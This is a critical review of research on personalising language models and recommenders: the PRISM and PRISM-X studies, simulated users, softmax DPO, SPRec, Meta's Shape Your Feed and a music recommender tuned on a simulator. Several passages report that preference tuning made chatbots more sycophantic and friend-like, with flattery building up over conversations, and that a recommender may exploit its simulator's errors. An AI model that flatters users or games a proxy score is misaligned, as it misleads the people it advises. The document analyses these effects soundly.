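For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first answered a survey about their background, values and experience of chatbots. They also described in their own words how they wanted an AI model to be instructed to behave.

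The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four chatbots from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation and offered two replies at every turn, which the participant rated in the same way. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person. The researchers told the chatbots to stay within 50 words so that replies would not win just by being long.

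In the survey, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Scores for whether it should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. But participants' survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular chatbot. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topic or task design may explain some of the mismatch.

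No chatbot suited everyone. The best one for the American participants would be their first choice 45% of the time if it appeared beside three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy a whole population. That is a fair argument for personalisation, but 45% is also far above the 25% expected by chance, so these participants' preferences overlapped considerably.

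### Four models side by side

For the follow-up, the researchers prepared four models. The generic model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same Llama after direct preference optimisation on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalised model used the same ratings plus the user embeddings and two-part loss of Li and colleagues. Each user's embedding was a mixture of ten shared vectors, so only the ten mixing weights were specific to that user.

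The prompted model had no extra tuning and was given information about the participant in its prompt. Each participant got one of four versions, which combined two kinds of prompt with two models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter one. One kind of prompt contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. The other also included the instructions the participant had written in 2023 and a profile that GPT-4o had composed from their old conversations and ratings.

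Every participant completed four rounds. Three repeated the kinds of conversation in the original study, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not included. In each round, the participant wrote one opening message, saw the four models' replies under labels such as "Model A", and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes. Finally, they ranked and rated the conversations and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10.

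| | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one on every measure in the table, and their lead was no smaller for emotional wellbeing. The average bid was $2.96, so people valued the personalised model roughly 15% more than the generic one. Participants may have thought harder about their bids than their ratings, because they had read that the study would sell them a subscription if they bid enough. They learned only afterwards that no subscription was on offer.

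However, the model that a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the favourite they named in only about 30 to 39% of cases, not far above chance. An assistant that treated this attention as a measure of preference would have been wrong about most participants.

When asked which reply felt personalised, participants picked the one they liked most in 79% of rounds. The pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, felt about as personalised as the personalised model. The prompted model felt least personalised, although it was the only one with a written description of the person. Participants seem to have taken a reply they liked as a sign that the model knew them, so a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that personalisation is working.

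### The gap between personalised and pooled tuning

The personalised model led the pooled one by 3.3 percentage points in first choices, 1.5 points in ratings and 10 cents a week in price. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference in ratings is statistically significant, while the differences in first choices and price narrowly miss the usual threshold. By the paper's estimate, participants would rank the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time after the full conversation, plus or minus two points.

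The rating difference is less secure than it looks, however. Technical failures interrupted 6.7% of conversations, and they affected the pooled model more than the others. A failure on the first turn cost a model about 56 rating points. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which gives the gap of 1.5 points, but the appendix also reports what happens under stricter rules:

| Treatment of failures | Personalised minus pooled, in rating points |
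|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 |
| Statistical adjustment (main result) | 1.5 |
| Drop every round with a failure | 0.7 |
| Drop every participant who met a failure | 0.4 |

The last row still includes 399 people. With a standard error of about 0.7 in the main analysis, a gap of 0.4 is indistinguishable from zero. The small lead in first choices is more robust and stays about the same size among those 399 people.

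The experiment also had no control in which participants talked to a model with somebody else's embedding. If people liked that model just as much, the ten personal weights would not be improving their experience, and any advantage would come from the different training method.

*PRISM-X* offers two explanations for the small gap. One is that people who disagree about a great deal still want similar things from a chatbot. The other is that a question can reveal something about the person asking. If people who raise a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, pooled tuning can learn that pattern without knowing who they are. The pooled data also included these participants' own ratings, so someone who returned to the same subjects in 2025 would get answers already shaped by people like them and, to a tiny extent, by themselves. Personal tuning might look better against a pooled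 model trained on a very different population.

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* used a quite different method on PRISM data and also found little difference. The method changes a model's internal activity as it writes, either in one direction for everybody or in a separate direction for each user. The separate directions predicted preferences best, but with a sample of 197 their lead was within sampling error.

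### Longer replies win

All four models had instructions to write about 50 words, but their first replies differed in length, averaging 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two tuned ones. Participants preferred longer replies, and an extra 100 characters multiplied a model's odds of being someone's first choice by 1.57.

At that rate, a lead of 49 characters over the generic model is enough to multiply the odds by about 1.25, and a shortfall of 44 characters would cut them to about 0.82. The prompted model's actual odds were 0.80 times the generic model's, so length could explain nearly all of its poor result. The researchers made the same check by adding length to their regressions:

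| Relative to generic | Odds of first choice | Adjusted for length | Odds of top rank | Adjusted for length | Rating | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

After the adjustment, the prompted model matches the generic one in first choices and rankings and trails it by two points in ratings. The personalised model keeps a modest advantage on all three measures. The paper concludes from this that personal tuning gives people something beyond longer text. That may be right for first choices, though the margin of error includes no advantage. In rankings, the pooled model keeps exactly as much of its lead as the personalised model does, which suggests a benefit of tuning in general.

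Adjusting for length can also remove part of what people liked, such as a useful example that made a reply longer. Over a whole conversation, preference can affect length too, because people may talk for longer with a model they enjoy. The first replies avoid this second problem because every participant saw them before any conversation had developed.

These differences were between replies of roughly 45 and 60 words. People who prefer 60 words to 50 might not prefer 600 to 500, which is closer to the usual length of an assistant's advice.

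### What the prompted model's defeat means

Among the four versions of the prompted model, the 70-billion-parameter ones were rated 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones, a gap as big as the gain from personalised tuning. The kind of profile in the prompt made a difference of only about 1 point. The paper nevertheless calls the differences between the versions minimal and pools all four.

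The fairest test of the profile compares the small Llama with and without one. In the paper's regressions, it averaged about 58 with a profile and 59 without, so the profile did not help or do much harm. Most of the prompted model's deficit in ratings came from the larger Llama. The study had no 70-billion-parameter model without a profile, so the results cannot show whether the profile made that model worse or participants disliked its replies anyway.

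Commercial assistants use much stronger models and more careful prompts, and the paper accepts that prompting probably works better there. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. The researchers drew facts about 50 real users from their past conversations with chatbots, selected the relevant ones, and had models use them to write replies. People judged the personalised reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Because the users were anonymous, other people had to judge the replies after reading about them, and could easily have missed what the users themselves would have liked. Even so, the result gives little reason to think stronger models alone have solved the problem.

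### How far the results apply

*PRISM-X* tuned only one size of model, with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some of what tuning added may be quality that a larger model would have had from the start. Or a larger model might learn more from the same ratings. Results from a single size can't distinguish these possibilities.

About a third of the original 1,500 volunteers returned for this study. They closely resemble the full group in gender, ethnicity and education, although 26% were 55 or older, compared with 20% before. Differences in attitude are harder to measure. People who found the first study tedious or the chatbots useless had little reason to return. This self-selection can't explain why the returning participants preferred the tuned models, since each judged all four, but people who stayed away might have been less impressed by any of the models.

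The method also depends on effort that ordinary users rarely make. Returning participants had already spent an average of more than an hour on the original study.

### What tuning changed

The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, for example by claiming to have shared the user's experiences. Specificity meant concrete content that suited the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking a clear position instead of hedging.

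Compared with the generic and prompted models, the two tuned models scored higher on the first three traits and slightly lower on opinionatedness. The researchers also estimated how many rating points went with each trait when the other traits and length stayed the same. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed to the tuned models' popularity:

| | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
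|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The tuned models led the other two by an average of 6.9 points, and these contributions add up to about 6. The calculation treats correlations as causes, so it is only weak evidence. It suggests that the largest single reason people liked the tuned models was their specific advice, which is a good reason because specific advice is usually better than platitudes. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for roughly a quarter of the lead.

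Sycophancy scores were low overall, and the personalised model had the highest average of the four, at 3.1 out of 10. GPT-5.4 scored consistently when it regraded the same conversation, but this doesn't show that people would call the same replies flattering. Some of what it marked as sycophancy may have been ordinary warmth, particularly when people talked about their emotional wellbeing.

The direction of the change is still worrying for a model that gives advice, because tuning strengthened every trait that people rewarded, whether or not it was good for them. GPT-4o's withdrawn update shows what the same pressure can do in a deployed system. Kirk and colleagues warned in 2024 that preferences can conflict with people's own interests, and gave the example of participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. *PRISM-X* measured preferences within minutes of a conversation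 and didn't check whether the advice was right or whether anyone followed it.

Sycophancy also built up during conversations with the tuned models. When a user became more agreeable or admiring, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and users were slightly more agreeable after a more sycophantic reply. Both effects were small, but these chats lasted only a few minutes, and people use assistants over months.

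### Which data people are willing to share

After the experiment, participants considered six ways in which an AI model could learn about them. They rated each for usefulness, comfort and how much control it left them, and the paper averages the three into a score out of 100:

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | 76 |
| Ratings of the model's replies | 73 |
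| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological traits, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

People preferred methods in which they deliberately tell the system something; the two active methods averaged 74 and the four passive ones 53. Chat history is the most important case in practice, because the memory features of the big assistants rely on it. Participants thought it would be useful (71) but were less convinced that it would leave them in control (58). The survey described a model with access to every past conversation and didn't mention a way to inspect or delete what it had learned. Mentioning one might have raised the control score.

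These answers came from people who had just been paid to rate replies, so they may be unusually tolerant of rating. They also judged each method from a one-sentence description. Even so, the ranking is a problem for personalised tuning, because the methods people find most acceptable require the most work from them.

### Preferences after two years

Between the 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of the 530 participants who used a language model every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Given the chance to edit the text, 47% did, changing 121 characters on average, about the length of a sentence.

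The researchers sorted the preferences in these instructions into 20 themes. Only one theme, a wish for guidance suited to the individual, became significantly more common, rising from 42% of the instructions in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

Asking people to endorse their own words invites agreement, so 92% is probably too high. It would have been fairer to ask them to write new instructions before showing them the old ones. The instructions were also general, and few people change their minds about whether an AI should be honest and polite. Judgements of particular replies are less stable. In the small repeat experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed about a third of their choices within three days. So a preference that someone holds for years may not help much to predict which of two replies they will like today.

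### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Human experiments like this are slow and expensive, so most developers of personalised methods ask a language model to play the users. *PRISM-X* tested this practice by repeating the whole experiment with GPT-4o. The model received each participant's demographic details, the description they gave of their values and the instructions they had written for AI models.

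In one version, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and predicted how that person would rank them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models on the same type of topic and ranked those. The researchers compared 1,855 of these simulated rankings with the real ones.

Across all participants, the simulation's estimates of the four models' popularity correlated with the human results at 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The two versions of the simulation disagreed on the closest contest, which was between the personalised and pooled models. GPT-4o put the personalised model narrowly ahead when it held its own conversations, as people did, but put the pooled model ahead when it read the human conversations.

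The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model in 40% of rounds when it read their conversations and in 32% when it held its own conversations. Random guessing would score 25%, and naming the personalised model every time would score about 31%, so the information about the participant added almost nothing when GPT-4o held its own conversations.

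Participants gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 69% of rounds, a figure the researchers used to estimate the limit set by people's own inconsistency. The two judgements were only minutes apart and concerned the same conversations, so consistency over several days would probably be lower. Even so, both versions of the simulation fell far short of 69%.

The simulation could be accurate for the group and wrong about individuals partly because its errors cancelled out. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of rounds and the last model best in 7%, while human choices were spread fairly evenly over the four positions, from 23% to 29%. Because the researchers shuffled the order each time, this bias helped every model equally over many rounds, though it could still decide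 the winner of a single round. GPT-4o also tended to choose longer and more specific replies, as people did, and this was enough to separate the tuned models from the rest.

### Simulated users are easier to please and easier to know

The simulated participants also behaved unlike the people they stood for. They tended to discuss topics such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Their messages were polished and wordy, and often repeated phrases from their own profiles. GPT-5.4 rated real users 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated users 2.3. Simulated users also routinely flattered the chatbot, which real users almost never did.

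The models' replies to simulated users were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated than their replies to real people. Simulated users grew more sycophantic as a conversation went on, but when they did, the model's next reply became slightly less sycophantic, the opposite of what happened with real people. A developer who tested only on simulated users would therefore get a misleading picture of how sycophancy develops in conversation.

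Simulated users' messages were also much more alike than real people's. The gap was widest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most from one another. Success with simulated users is probably least likely to carry over to real people for advice on personal problems.

When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants, it chose personalised over ordinary tuning in 62 to 66% of comparisons, with ties counted as wins. Real participants preferred personalised tuning in 51% of comparisons. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the human result is what matters to users. It also agrees with the small gains that other methods have shown on real people's recorded choices.

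A simulated user can help find out whether a method produces replies that most people would dislike, but it is a much weaker test of personalisation, which has to satisfy one person whose tastes may differ from the majority's. The test can also be circular. If the simulated user judges replies by a written profile, and the assistant has learned from feedback generated from that same profile, success shows that the assistant can recover the profile. Real people, however, have tastes they have never written down, and they often ignore the tastes they have written down.

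GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the study, and the researchers gave it only a simple prompt. They recommend shuffling the order of replies, starting conversations from current news and training simulated users to write more like people. Using newer models may not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that recent models, acting as judges, still scored personalised replies higher than people did. Reward models trained on the human ratings matched those ratings only modestly.

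Simulated conversations also make it too easy to learn about the user. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract lasting facts about users, human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than simulated. More than half of the doubtful cases came from reading too much into thin evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In another case, the model credited a user with five years of marketing experience that belonged to a fictional applicant in a cover letter.

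## Recommending items: training on choices, and Meta's Shape Your Feed

Researchers paid the PRISM participants to rate replies. Shops, streaming services and social feeds collect preference data without asking, by recording which items their customers pick and which they leave. A language model can learn to recommend from these records in much the same way as it learns to write replies people like. But a choice is weaker evidence of preference than a rating, because nobody knows what the customer thought of the items they left.

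### From a viewing history to a training example

*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic method. Each prompt lists the items a user has chosen so far and a set of candidates, and the model must predict the title of the candidate the user chose next. Ordinary fine-tuning on these titles comes before preference tuning, because an untuned Llama 2 gave a valid answer to fewer than half of the prompts.

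Fine-tuning shows the model only correct answers. DPO also needs rejected ones, and Chen and colleagues draw them at random from the items the user didn't choose. Standard DPO compares two outputs at a time, but someone who picks a film passes over many others. Softmax DPO therefore compares the chosen item with several rejected ones at once. Let s(y) be the implicit score from ordinary DPO, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The probability that the user picks *a* over rejected items b₁ to b_K is then

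P = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b₁)) + … + exp(s(b_K)))

and the loss is −log P. With a single rejected item, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a user has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, and then chooses *Arrival*. The random draw of rejected films produces *Interstellar*, *Notting Hill* and *Toy Story*. Partway through training, with β at 1, the numbers might look like this:

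| Film | Score | exp(score) | Share of total | Push from this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrival* (chosen) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 31% | up 0.69 |
| *Interstellar* | 1.0 | 2.72 | 51% | down 0.51 |
| *Notting Hill* | −0.5 | 0.61 | 11% | down 0.11 |
| *Toy Story* | −1.0 | 0.37 | 7% | down 0.07 |

P is 0.31, so the loss is 1.18. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes each score. *Interstellar* gets 74% of the downward push because its score is the highest of the three. It would get 58% in three separate DPO comparisons. Chen and colleagues consider the larger share an advantage, since a model learns more from a plausible wrong answer than from an obviously wrong one.

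With three rejected items per example, softmax DPO picked the right candidate 65% of the time on music data from LastFM, 53% on MovieLens films and 67% on Goodreads books. The best earlier language-model recommender in the comparison scored 45 to 53%. Ordinary DPO with the same number of rejected items was 0.3 to 3.2 points behind softmax DPO, so most of that lead doesn't come from the softmax. Softmax DPO also needs less computation, because it processes the chosen title once instead of once per pair.

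Accuracy on LastFM kept improving as rejected items were added, up to 15, the most Chen and colleagues tried. *DynamicPO* (2026) reports that adding more can make performance collapse, and attributes this to an imbalance between rejected items the model already distinguishes easily and those near the boundary. The film example suggests how that could happen. Adding twelve films with a score of −1 would cut *Interstellar*'s share of the downward push from 74% to 34%, even though it is the only film the model still ranks above the right answer.

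### Why an unchosen item is weak evidence

The loss pushes *Interstellar* down the most, even though this user would probably enjoy it. Someone who compares two chat replies has read both, but someone who watched *Arrival* may not have rejected *Interstellar*. They may never have come across it on the site, may have seen it in the cinema, or may plan to watch it later. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) calls such items false negatives.

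Drawing rejected items at random from a large catalogue limits the number of wrong labels, because most of the items really are irrelevant to the user. But the model learns little from irrelevant items. It could learn more from rejected items closer to the user's taste, though these are also more likely to be mislabelled.

Tests on recorded choices have the same weakness. A recommendation counts as correct only if the user chose that item next, so recommending *Interstellar* to someone who chose another film would be an error even if they would have loved it. The old recommender also influenced those choices by selecting what people saw. A good score therefore shows that a model can predict what people chose under the old system, which is only part of what a good recommender should do.

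One response is to look for better evidence of dislike. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) selects rejected items that have statistical support in a company's records, but warns that even these items don't reveal what a customer dislikes. *CoNRec* (2026) uses items that people have explicitly rated down. It criticises platforms that respond to a dislike by blocking a whole category, because a customer who dislikes bulky shoes may still want slim ones.

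### Concentration on a few items

Training on choices can also make a recommender suggest the same few items to everybody. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, explain why. Suppose users with a certain history choose item y with probability p(y), and the developer draws rejected items with probability q(y). Among pairs that contain items *a* and *b*, the number in which *a* is the chosen one is proportional to p(a)q(b), and the number in which *b* is the chosen one is proportional to p(b)q(a). The scores that fit these pairs best are log(p/q), and the exact DPO solution becomes

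π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (p(y) / q(y))^(1/β)

When the draw is uniform, q is the same for every item, so training multiplies each item's probability by its popularity to the power 1/β. An item twice as popular as another therefore gets 1,024 times the boost at β = 0.1, and twice the boost at β = 1, the value Chen and colleagues used. Even β = 1 exaggerates popularity, because the fine-tuned reference model already recommends items roughly as often as people choose them, so the item that is twice as popular ends up about four times as likely to be recommended.

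Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 items in five popularity groups and a model that had no information about the user. After DPO, nearly all the model's recommendations came from the most popular group. The most popular item is a sensible single guess for a stranger, but it becomes a problem when a service recommends it to everybody, because people can't choose items they never see, and their choices become the next round of training data.

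SPRec's remedy is self-play. In each round, the current model recommends an item for every history in the training data, and that item becomes the rejected one, paired with the item the user chose. An item that the model recommends too often is rejected often, which lowers its probability. In the formula, q is now the model's own distribution, and this pressure disappears once the model recommends each item as often as people choose it. Each round also includes some ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen items, without which accuracy on MovieLens fell by half.

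This is the percentage of all recommendations that went to the three most recommended items:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Softmax DPO | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 26 | 24 | 15 |
| Goodreads | 32 | 33 | 22 |
| CDs and vinyl | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Steam (video games) | 39 | 35 | 26 |

Self-play clearly spreads recommendations more widely. But softmax DPO concentrated recommendations no more than fine-tuning did on three of the four datasets, which doesn't fit the claim that DPO makes concentration much worse. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that softmax DPO reduced popularity bias, measured as the gap between the popularity of a recommended item and that of the items in the user's history. The large increase in concentration came from a model that had no information about the user, so the problem probably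 affects mainly new users.

The effect on accuracy is unclear. SPRec's top five included the right item more often than softmax DPO's on MovieLens (3.9% against 3.1%) but less often on Goodreads (3.3% against 4.2%). Each gap is eight or nine hits in about 1,000 tests. The percentages are low because the model had to find the item in the whole catalogue, not in a short list of candidates.

Self-play also makes false negatives more likely, since the rejected item is now the model's best guess at what the user would like. One fix, from the robust DPO paper that describes this problem, is to draw the rejected item at random from the highest-scoring candidates, so that training doesn't repeatedly penalise the same promising item. Ding and colleagues use a small conventional recommender to estimate how likely it is that the user would really dislike the rejected items, and require a smaller gap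 in scores when this is doubtful. Their full method reached 75% on Goodreads, compared with 67% for softmax DPO. Most of the gain came from letting similar users share rejected items, which gives each user many more rejected items to train on. The adjustment for doubtful items added about two points.

*Align³GR* (2025) begins with self-play and then trains on feedback from real users. Such feedback is scarce, but it can include a person's own statement that they don't want an item, which a viewing history lacks.

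### From a request to a feed

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built to let people make such statements about their social media feed. Ordinary feed ranking uses past behaviour to predict whether someone will click on a post or linger over it. A tap on "Show Less" affects those predictions, but it doesn't reveal whether the person objected to the topic, the author or the tone.

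Shape Your Feed offers several ways to be more specific. Under a post, the user can tap a "pill", a short reason that a language model has written for that post. The user can also pick or type topics on a settings page, or talk to Meta's assistant. The paper gives the example of a user who wants more technology news without the hype about AI. A language model separates this request into an interest and a dislike and adds both to a written profile of the user. The model merges duplicates, strengthens interests that keep coming up and deletes entries that contradict each other. It also adds related interests, so the profile can include things the user never asked for.

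The new interest triggers a background search for matching posts, which the system stores for later. When it assembles the feed, it mixes some of these with the posts that the ordinary ranking has selected, and describes each post in words. A tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then takes the profile and the whole list of posts as input and gives every post an alignment score. The score is positive if the post matches an interest and negative if it matches a dislike. The system removes any post below a threshold and sorts the rest by

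final score = α · alignment + (1 − α) · predicted engagement

For example, with α at 0.4 and a threshold of −0.5 (the scores are also invented):

| Post | Alignment | Predicted engagement | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new phone chip | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Claim that AI will replace all doctors next year | −0.9 | 0.7 | removed |

Predicted engagement alone would have ranked these posts in the opposite order. With α at 0.1, the AI post would still be removed, but the photo would rank above the chip report, with a score of 0.54 to 0.35. Meta, not the user, sets α, which determines how much weight a stated preference gets relative to a revealed one.

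Judging each post separately is less crude than the category blocking that *CoNRec* criticises. But if the model removes a post by mistake, the user never sees it, so can't object.

### Two training stages

Shape Your Feed is a case of context-based personalisation, and Meta uses preference tuning to make the shared model better at applying users' profiles.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on past feeds, where each example contains a profile and a set of candidate posts. Too few users give explicit feedback to label these examples, so Meta has larger language models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL, vote on whether each post fits the profile. These models agreed with people 96% of the time on a benchmark with several human reviewers. Maverick also writes a short reason for each label, and the smaller model trains on both. Xu and colleagues deliberately keep real users' feedback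 out of this stage.

That feedback enters in the second stage, DPO. When a user taps "Show Less" or dismisses a post, the system can build a preference pair from a post the person saw and objected to. This is much better evidence of dislike than someone not choosing a film they never came across. Where users gave no feedback, the judges again supply the comparison. Meta repeats this stage regularly to keep improving the model. The paper doesn't report what share of the pairs came from users, so it is hard to separate the benefit of their feedback from the benefit of more judge labels.

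### Accuracy near 99%, F1 near 80%

Meta first tested the model against labels from the same judges:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with a few examples in the prompt | 83.84% | 47.06% | 60.22% | 53.00% |
| After fine-tuning | 98.21% | 78.20% | 74.86% | 76.97% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 98.85% | 79.16% | 79.41% | 79.51% |

Precision is the share of posts labelled as matches that were real matches. Recall is the share of real matches that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

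Accuracy is so much higher because very few posts match a user's profile, and it is easy to be right about the others. The final model was right about 79.4% of matching posts and 99.4% of the rest, which gives an overall accuracy of 98.85% if about 2.75% of posts match. In 10,000 posts, there would then be 275 matches, and the model would find 218, miss 57 and wrongly flag 58 other posts. That is only 115 mistakes, but the model would miss about a fifth of the matches, and about a fifth of the posts it flagged would be wrong. A model that always answered "no match" would find none of the matches and still be 97.25% accurate.

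The table also gives an F1 of 79.51%, which is higher than both the precision and the recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it cannot exceed both; the correct value is about 79.3%. More importantly, the untuned model's figures are consistent with each other only if about 15% of the posts were matches. That model may have been tested on a different set of posts from the tuned one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

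Testing the small model against the judges' labels mostly shows how well it has learned to imitate the judges. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested it on 1,029 samples that people had labelled and that were kept from the judges. Accuracy was 95.8%, precision 75.6% and recall 74.7%. Those percentages correspond to finding 65 of 87 matching posts, with 21 false alarms. Without tuning, Llama 3 8B and the 70-billion-parameter version each found 43, with 90 and 12 false alarms respectively. Tuning the small model thus did more to find matches than using a model nearly nine times the size.

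With 87 matches, the margin of error on recall is about nine points either way, so the result is consistent with the 79.4% from the judges' labels. The human labels measure whether a post fits the written profile. If the profile misrepresents the user, the model can judge the fit correctly and still show a post that doesn't suit the user.

### The live experiment

Meta then ran a randomised experiment on part of its live traffic for several months, with adult users in the United States and Canada. The control group had the usual ranking and a fixed set of feedback options, such as "spam". The treatment group had Shape Your Feed but could use it only by tapping pills, so the experiment didn't test typed requests, voice or conversations with the assistant.

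Users who could choose between the two kinds of pill picked one written for the post 76% of the time. A further group got the new pills without the profile-based changes to the feed:

| Change relative to the control group | New pills only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback interface | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
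| New-interest consumption | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. New-interest consumption tracks whether people take up new subjects and stay with them.

The pills on their own got people to tap more, but the feed improved only when the system acted on those taps. The pills-only control rules out the possibility that people disliked fewer posts simply because they had a better way to give negative feedback.

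The effects are small. If the control group disliked 1,000 posts, a group of the same size with the full system would dislike about 973. The effects are averaged over everyone in the experiment, and most people probably never used a pill. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rarely give feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking. The effect on people who use the controls could be much larger, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

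The experiment also cannot show what preference tuning contributed, because the full system added the profile, the search for new posts, the tuned model and the removal of unwanted posts all at once. No group had a model with fine-tuning but without DPO, so the only evidence that DPO helped is the offline gain of about 2.5 points in F1.

Fewer dislikes are a more meaningful result than more clicks because a dislike is a judgement the user chose to express, though only about one post. Xu and colleagues hope that explanations such as "Because you asked for more [Topic X]" will increase trust, but in the experiment they didn't ask users whether they trusted the feed or believed it followed their requests. They also didn't measure whether users were glad of the time they spent on it. Someone who wants to use social media less could spend longer on a feed because it has fewer annoying posts, and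 then regret it.

### Training and testing on the same simulator

Some recommenders optimise for how people feel instead of what they click. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes one from LUCID, a company that provides music for relaxation, focus and sleep, and for older people with conditions such as dementia. Before and after a session, listeners can report their valence (how pleasant they feel) and arousal (how energised they feel), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommender is a neural network trained on representations of songs, not a language model, but LUCID tunes it with DPO.

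Experimenting on listeners with dementia would be risky, because they may be unable to skip a distressing song or tell anyone about it. Chan and colleagues therefore trained a simulator on records from 939 users. Given a listener's history and a song, it predicts how much of the song the person will play, whether they will like it, and their valence and arousal. In each DPO pair, the rejected item is a song that a real listener responded to badly. The preferred item is the replacement with the highest predicted valence and arousal, so no listener has compared the two.

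The same simulator then scored the result. Compared with a model trained to copy LUCID's existing recommender, predicted valence was 4.0% higher and predicted arousal 3.7% higher, but predicted liking and listening time were 4 to 5% lower. A policy that always chose the song with the highest predicted score did far better on valence and arousal, but it used only about 14 songs, roughly 0.2% of the catalogue.

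Chan and colleagues warn that the gains may partly come from exploiting the simulator's errors. Suppose ten songs would all leave a listener with a valence of 0.48, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten predictions would average about 0.56. A recommender that learned to pick that song would appear to improve the listener's mood by 16%, when the true improvement was zero. Testing it on the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the simulator would make the same error again.

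Chan and colleagues' own results also give reason to doubt this simulator. It explained 43% of the variation in valence and 38% in arousal among new listeners, which they take as support for using it to rank songs. But it still explained 40% and 38% when they removed the recommended song from its input, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the listener's history. The results are therefore weak evidence that it can tell which song would make a listener feel better, which is the only thing DPO needs it to do.

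The target is also questionable, because the score in this experiment rewarded higher arousal for everyone, which is wrong for someone trying to calm down or fall asleep. Chan and colleagues say future work could match the target to what the listener wants.

Simulators can still be useful. *PRISM-X* found that GPT-4o could estimate which models a group would prefer, even though it predicted individuals' preferences badly. Chan and colleagues cite *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as evidence that simulated responses to playlists can track those of real users, but that work simulated listening behaviour, which is far easier to record than mood. Where the risks are lower, a company can also test on real people. The Chinese app Douyin Music, for example, compared the language-model recommender in *MuChator* (2026) with its existing music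 search for about a month.

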